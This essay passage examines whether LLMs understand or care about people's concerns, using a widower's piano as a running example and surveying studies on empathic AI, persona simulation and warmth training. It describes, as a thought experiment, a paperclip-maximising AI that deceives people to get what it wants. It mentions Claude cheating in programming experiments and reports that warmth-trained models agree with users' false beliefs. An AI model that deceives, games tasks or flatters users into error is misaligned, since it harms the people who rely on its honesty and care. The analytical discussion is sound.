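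Thornton could respond that an LLM doesn't average everyone's words equally, because its reply depends on what the widower tells it. If he mentions the mockery, the LLM can draw on what people have written about guilt after a death. That is true, so the quality of the reply depends heavily on how much he is willing to reveal.

### Whether someone chose to listen

People may reveal more to a machine because they are less afraid that it will judge them. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that this often happens with virtual agents, as part of its case for empathic AI. The widower might tell an LLM what he has never told his friend. The LLM would then have a better chance than the friend of understanding him correctly, so the advantage concerns understanding as well as comfort.

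Inzlicht and colleagues leave aside whether AI really empathises and ask whether its expressions of empathy help those who receive them. They argue that an LLM doesn't tire, avoid strangers or favour its own group. Paul Bloom, one of the co-authors, has criticised human empathy for this kind of bias. However, their evidence that an LLM is tireless and impartial came from trying ChatGPT themselves, not from a controlled experiment. They also warn that users may become vulnerable to manipulation, lose patience with friends whose sympathy has limits, or get support for treating someone badly. They think it is dishonest to offer such empathy without telling people it comes from a machine.

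Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) with Wenger and Cameron summarises the psychologist Anat Perry's objection that AI leaves out something essential. Empathy takes effort, so a friend who makes that effort for the widower shows him that he matters. An LLM makes no emotional effort for anyone. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, and regard this as a question for experiments.

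The experimental results so far are mixed. Participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, although Wenger says it is unclear whether they meant this literally or were answering as if the AI were a person. Replies rated higher for effort were also rated higher for empathy, and this link was stronger for human replies. Perry can also point to the studies by Rubin and colleagues, in which the human label mattered most when a reply expressed feeling or concern. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review that she and Inzlicht co-wrote with others, concludes that people still prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

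But people may value someone's choice to be with them more than the effort of understanding them. An old friend might see at once why the widower turned the dealer away, and the widower would hardly mind that it had been easy. It may matter more to him that the friend chose to come when he could have been elsewhere. An LLM answers anyone who types, so the widower can't infer from its attention that he matters to it more than the next user does. Cameron similarly suggests that the empathy most people crave comes from those who know them and choose to be with them. None of Wenger's studies tested this, because the human writers were research assistants, crisis responders and other strangers.

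If Perry is right about choice, people have a reason to want empathy from one another, but that doesn't show that a machine can't understand them. An LLM that understood the widower perfectly would still not have chosen him, and a friend could choose him, giving up every Thursday to sit with him, without understanding that he was ashamed.

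## Understanding a concern and caring about it

The friend who gives up his Thursdays cares about the widower without understanding him, and somebody else might understand the widower without caring. So when people claim that an AI system understands what matters to us, they could mean any of four things:

- It predicts what people want. For example, it expects the widower to refuse the dealer's money.
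- It grasps why they want it. It can explain the refusal, and work out what he would do if his reasons changed.
- It knows what that is like for them, including how the dread feels at eight o'clock.
- It gives their concerns weight in what it does. If it were writing letters for the dealer, the widower's grief would make it less willing to press him.

### A con artist and a clumsy friend

A con artist reads a woman's obituary and calls on her widower. After an hour's conversation, he has worked out that the widower was insulted by an offer of money for the piano and would like children to play it. He comes back with a brochure for a music school that doesn't exist and promises to name a practice room after the wife. The widower gives him the piano, and the con artist sells it that weekend.

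The con artist understood the widower far better than the dealer did. The widower's concerns also influenced everything the con artist did, so giving a concern weight must mean more than being influenced by it. A person gives a concern weight if they treat serving it as a reason to do something, and harming it as a reason not to, even when they gain nothing by it. The con artist was considerate only because it worked, and he would have been rude if rudeness had worked better.

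The clumsy friend spends a month's wages to have the piano restored while the widower is away. The restorer replaces the worn ivory on the keys and polishes out the ring that the wife's teacup left on the lid. The friend cares a great deal about the widower's happiness, but he has destroyed what the widower loved most about the piano.

So a person can understand a concern without caring about it, or care about it without understanding it well, but the two cases are not quite symmetrical. The friend could not have tried to help without knowing that the piano mattered, so caring about someone's concerns takes at least a rough idea of what they are. Caring also gives him a reason to find out more, and he will probably ask next time, whereas the con artist's understanding gives him no reason to start caring.

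The con artist shows that someone can understand a person without caring about that person. This doesn't contradict Haugeland or Lemelin, who hold that a being that cares about nothing can't understand anything, because he does care about money and about staying out of prison.

Knowing what an experience is like may be more closely connected to caring. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) claims that superintelligent machines could reliably benefit us only if they understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that others can thwart and experiences that can distress us. That seems too strong, since the autistic pupil reliably benefits the widower by following her notes about Thursdays. But her notes cover only what he has told her, and someone who knew what the dread was like might notice other things that would set it off. The essay's claim is therefore more plausible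 for situations that nobody has described in advance. Even then, knowing what an experience is like wouldn't be enough, since a torturer may know what pain is like.

### Paperclips and levers

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have argued for years about knowing and caring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished the two in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by making one's own brain behave like it. He thinks humans have to do this because brains are too complicated for anyone to work out a good theory of them from scratch in a lifetime. He uses "sympathy" for the further step of smiling when others smile and wincing when they wince. He suggests that sympathy evolved easily because the brain already had machinery for mirroring other people.

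Yudkowsky thinks humans need empathy to understand other people, but an AI would not. It could run a separate model of a person, perhaps with quite different algorithms, without changing its own state. He illustrates the danger with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. While it needed people's help, it would study what makes them friendly and act accordingly, perhaps even smiling, but it would see them as something to operate, like a machine with levers.

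His paperclip maximiser chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the AI takes action a, and U(o) is how much the AI values that outcome. Suppose an AI values getting the widower's piano at 100 and values nothing else. It estimates that raising the offer has a 5% chance of success, for an expected utility of 5, and that inventing a music school has a 70% chance, for an expected utility of 70, so it invents the school. Everything it learns about grief makes its estimates of P more accurate, but U still gives no weight to the widower's grief.

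This account clearly explains how a system could understand people without caring about them, but it assumes a design that keeps the two separate. Engineers don't give an LLM one component for probabilities and another for values, so it is much harder to tell whether an LLM represents the widower's grief only as a fact about him or also treats it as a reason to leave him alone.

### The genie and the broom

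In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a wish-granting machine and a man whose elderly mother is in a burning building. If he wishes only for her to be far from the building, the machine may throw her out of it. Adding a button that he can press if he regrets the result doesn't help, because a falling beam might kill him before he reaches it. He wants his mother to be safe and healthy, and he wants a great deal else that he would never think to mention.

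A more intelligent machine might know what he meant and still not act on it, as Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed that a superintelligent AI would understand our values. But its programmers would have to give it goals before it was that intelligent, when neither they nor it could state those values properly. Once it understood what they had wanted, it would still pursue the goals it had, and it would have no reason to replace them.

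*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argued that LLMs should make people like Yudkowsky and Bensinger more optimistic. Barnett accepted that they had never doubted that an advanced AI would *understand* human values. But he thought they had expected separate difficulties in writing down what people value in a form a machine could use and in making the machine care about it. For example, in a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI because Mickey's instruction left out so much of what Mickey cared about.

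Barnett pointed out that by 2023 anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and usually get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. GPT-4 also generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett claimed that it was close to solving the problem of writing down human values, not that it cared about them. His reason was that people could consult its judgement openly. An AI that merely understood our values, by contrast, might lie about them or keep quiet.

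Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the difficulty is getting the right values into an AI's preferences, rather than into its predictions. He added that human values are so complicated that nobody will get them into an AI's preferences by accident.

Another critic objected that a program could phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas an LLM could be part of the system and check every step. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes the rest of the system acts on the LLM's judgment. The con artist could have asked a kind friend at every step whether the widower would be hurt, and used the answers to deceive him better.

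Vojta Kovarik, who also commented on Barnett's article, was willing to say that current LLMs care about our preferences. He thought the problem was to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. They would have to apply our preferences correctly in new situations, have no competing goals, and keep caring when they were pursuing something hard for a long time. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them.

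Barnett provides good evidence that LLMs can predict what people want, and some evidence that they grasp why. LLMs also usually do what people mean, which suggests that they give people's wishes some weight, but a con artist does what people want too when it's profitable. So researchers need cases where a concern conflicts with the task. They could have an LLM negotiate for the dealer, with instructions that mention only price, and compare how hard it presses widowers who would be hurt by pressure with how hard it presses sellers who wouldn't mind it. They would separately ask the LLM which sellers would be hurt. If it identified them correctly but pressed them just as hard as the others, it would understand their concern without giving it weight.

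The cheating in Anthropic's 2026 programming experiments doesn't show whether Claude misjudged what the programmers wanted or understood it but gave it too little weight. It also reveals little about how Claude would treat a widower.

### A test using the piano

Researchers can test whether an LLM can predict what someone wants and understand why they want it without settling whether the LLM cares. Suppose the widower agrees to help. He tells the LLM about the dealer's visit and anything else he likes, and the researchers privately ask him what he would do in several new situations. The test has four parts.

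The LLM first predicts what he would do. The situations have to separate different explanations of his refusal, or a crude rule will do as well as real understanding. Here are three:

| New situation | If he is only following the usual pattern of keeping a spouse's instrument | If he wants people to play it | If he is making amends for mocking her playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former pupil asks to have it | He refuses | He agrees | He refuses, because he would be letting himself off |
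| A museum wants to display it, locked, with a plaque about his wife | He refuses | He refuses | He agrees |
| He finds a letter in which his wife laughs about his teasing | He still keeps it | He still wants people to play it | He may be ready to part with it |

The dealer's rule gives the same answer every time. An LLM should get credit only for doing better than this rule, and better than it would if told only the widower's age and that his wife had died.

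Next, the LLM has to name a fact that would change his mind. If he is ashamed, the letter is such a fact. If he wants people to play the piano, it might be that nobody can repair it. This is harder than prediction, because the LLM has to find the important fact itself instead of being told it. The researchers then describe the fact to the widower and ask whether it would make a difference. They should also try a few facts that sound sad but ought to be irrelevant, to check that he isn't just agreeing with everything.

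In the third part, the LLM explains his refusal to him in terms he can accept. He should see its explanation alongside others it wrote for other bereaved people, with the obvious details removed, and pick out his own. His acceptance is useful evidence, but he could reject a true explanation because it embarrasses him, or accept a flattering one. If he denies being ashamed but then chooses the museum over the pupil, his choice is probably better evidence than his denial. An LLM that understood him might also realise that he would find it hard to hear about his shame, and mention it gently.

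Finally, the LLM has to recognize when it needs more information. In some versions, the widower's account should leave two explanations open, and the LLM should ask a question that distinguishes them, such as whether he used to enjoy hearing his wife play. Asking who made the piano wouldn't help. In other versions, he has already explained everything, and the LLM should lose points for asking a further question. Otherwise it could score well by asking questions every time. The researchers would also check whether its predictions improve once it has the answer.

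Testing with one widower would prove little, so the researchers would need many people with different concerns. They would also need to write new situations each time, in case an LLM had learned the old ones in training. A functionalist would say that an LLM that did well on all four parts understood why these people wanted what they wanted. But this wouldn't show that the LLM cared about them, since the con artist would also do very well because he knows exactly which question to ask.

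### Simulating a thousand people

Studies of how well LLMs predict particular people's answers cover only part of such a test. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and followed up on what they said. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and other subjects, and answered them again two weeks later.

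In a revised version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. It never saw the answers it was predicting.

| Method | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| LLM with demographic facts such as age, race and political leaning | 60.4% |
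| LLM with the interview | 69.4% |
| LLM with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The person's own consistency is a sensible standard, since nobody can expect an LLM to predict answers that people change at random. But reporting accuracy as a share of that consistency can make results sound better than they are. The original version of the study became known for simulations that were 85% as accurate as people's own second answers. Always choosing the most common answer would score 75% by that measure, based on the figures in the revised version.

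The interviews clearly helped, sometimes because the LLM drew sensible inferences from them. For example, if someone mentioned being a full-time student, it could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. But the decision trees did just as well as the LLM with the most information, though they had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. Decision trees are a statistical method that finds patterns in those answers, such as which views on religion tend to go with which views on marriage. Like the improved dealer, they do this without understanding what the questions mean. So we can't conclude from 73% accuracy on this survey that the LLM grasped anyone's reasons.

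Participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interview and survey answers didn't help the LLM predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with those answers and 0.27 with only demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. This matters because what people give up is often the best sign of how much they care about something. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money is at stake. The widower could sincerely tell an interviewer that he would never sell the piano, and then sell it to pay for repairs when his roof fell in.

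Three of the researchers later founded Simile, which develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Digital twins and flattened groups

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public collection of about 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions on personality, abilities and preferences. To make each "digital twin", they gave an LLM, usually GPT-4.1, all of one person's answers. They ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and compared each twin's responses with the real person's.

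The average correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the LLM knew just 14 demographic facts. On a measure of how close the answers were, where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, an LLM with the demographic facts scored 0.746, an LLM that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Using other LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made little difference.

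These two measures can give different results. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If an LLM predicts 3 for both, each prediction is off by one point and nothing distinguishes the two people. If it predicts 3 and 5, each prediction is still off by one point, but the predictions correctly show which person feels less in control. The twins' extra information mostly helped distinguish people from each other, as in the second case.

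Peng and colleagues set a harder task than Park and colleagues did, often asking the twins questions far from anything they had information about. They also calculated the correlation across people for each question, which shows whether an LLM can tell people apart. An LLM can do well across many questions just by knowing which opinions are popular. The harder task is more relevant to the widower, because his answers to 500 questions about personality and prices might include nothing about his wife.

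The twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of an LLM with no personal information than to those of the person it was supposed to copy. The differences between twins depended heavily on demographic facts. Similarly, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warn in a 2025 paper, cited by Park and colleagues, that LLMs used in place of human participants can misportray social groups and understate the differences within them. An LLM that did this to elderly widowers would describe them all as grieving in the same way, and would miss one who was relieved that the house was quiet.

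More information about the person can reduce this problem. When Park and colleagues gave their LLM only a short paragraph the person had written, its answers matched the demographic stereotype more often than they matched the person's own answers. When it had the interview and survey answers, its answers matched the person's slightly more often than the stereotype. Some flattening remained, since the simulated answers still varied less than the real ones.

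### The cost of training for warmth

Developers who want an LLM to care about people might begin by training it to sound caring. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tests how such training affects accuracy. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and LLMs and had the LLMs' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five LLMs, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

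The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm versions were more likely to agree with it.

The researchers also trained two of the LLMs on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold versions made about as many mistakes as the originals or fewer, so the warmth caused the problem, not the extra training. Most of the warm versions did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become generally less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people make a similar trade-off when they tell white lies to protect a friendship.

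Suppose the widower writes that he is miserable and can't sleep, and that he believes it's safe to take his sleeping pills with whisky. Someone who cared about him would correct him, even if it felt awkward. A warm LLM that agrees with him sounds more caring but gives his welfare less weight. The experiment therefore shows that a warm style is poor evidence that a system gives people's concerns weight. It doesn't show that warmth must make an LLM agree with false beliefs, because the researchers trained for warmth alone, and a developer could train an LLM to be both warm and accurate. It also doesn't show that warm LLMs understand people less well, because the questions were about facts and not about anyone's concerns.

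The table below matches each claim about an AI system to the evidence that bears on it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts what people want | It does better than a general rule about people like them, in new situations | Park and colleagues found that long interviews improved predictions of attitudes but not of choices about money. Peng and colleagues found only small gains on unfamiliar subjects. |
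| It grasps why they want it | It names facts that would change their minds, gives explanations they recognise, and asks the right question when it doesn't know | LLMs often give sensible reasons, but theory-of-mind tests found some of them inconsistent when the story changed. Survey predictions don't test this. |
| It knows what that is like for them | It has states that work as the feelings do, and its reports depend on those states | Anthropic found emotion patterns that affect Claude's choices, but not evidence that Claude feels anything. Moving descriptions don't count, because LLMs learn them from people. |
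| It gives their concerns weight | It serves their concerns when this conflicts with its task and brings it no reward | LLMs usually do what people mean, as Barnett argued, but sometimes cheat. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warm style can go with worse advice. |
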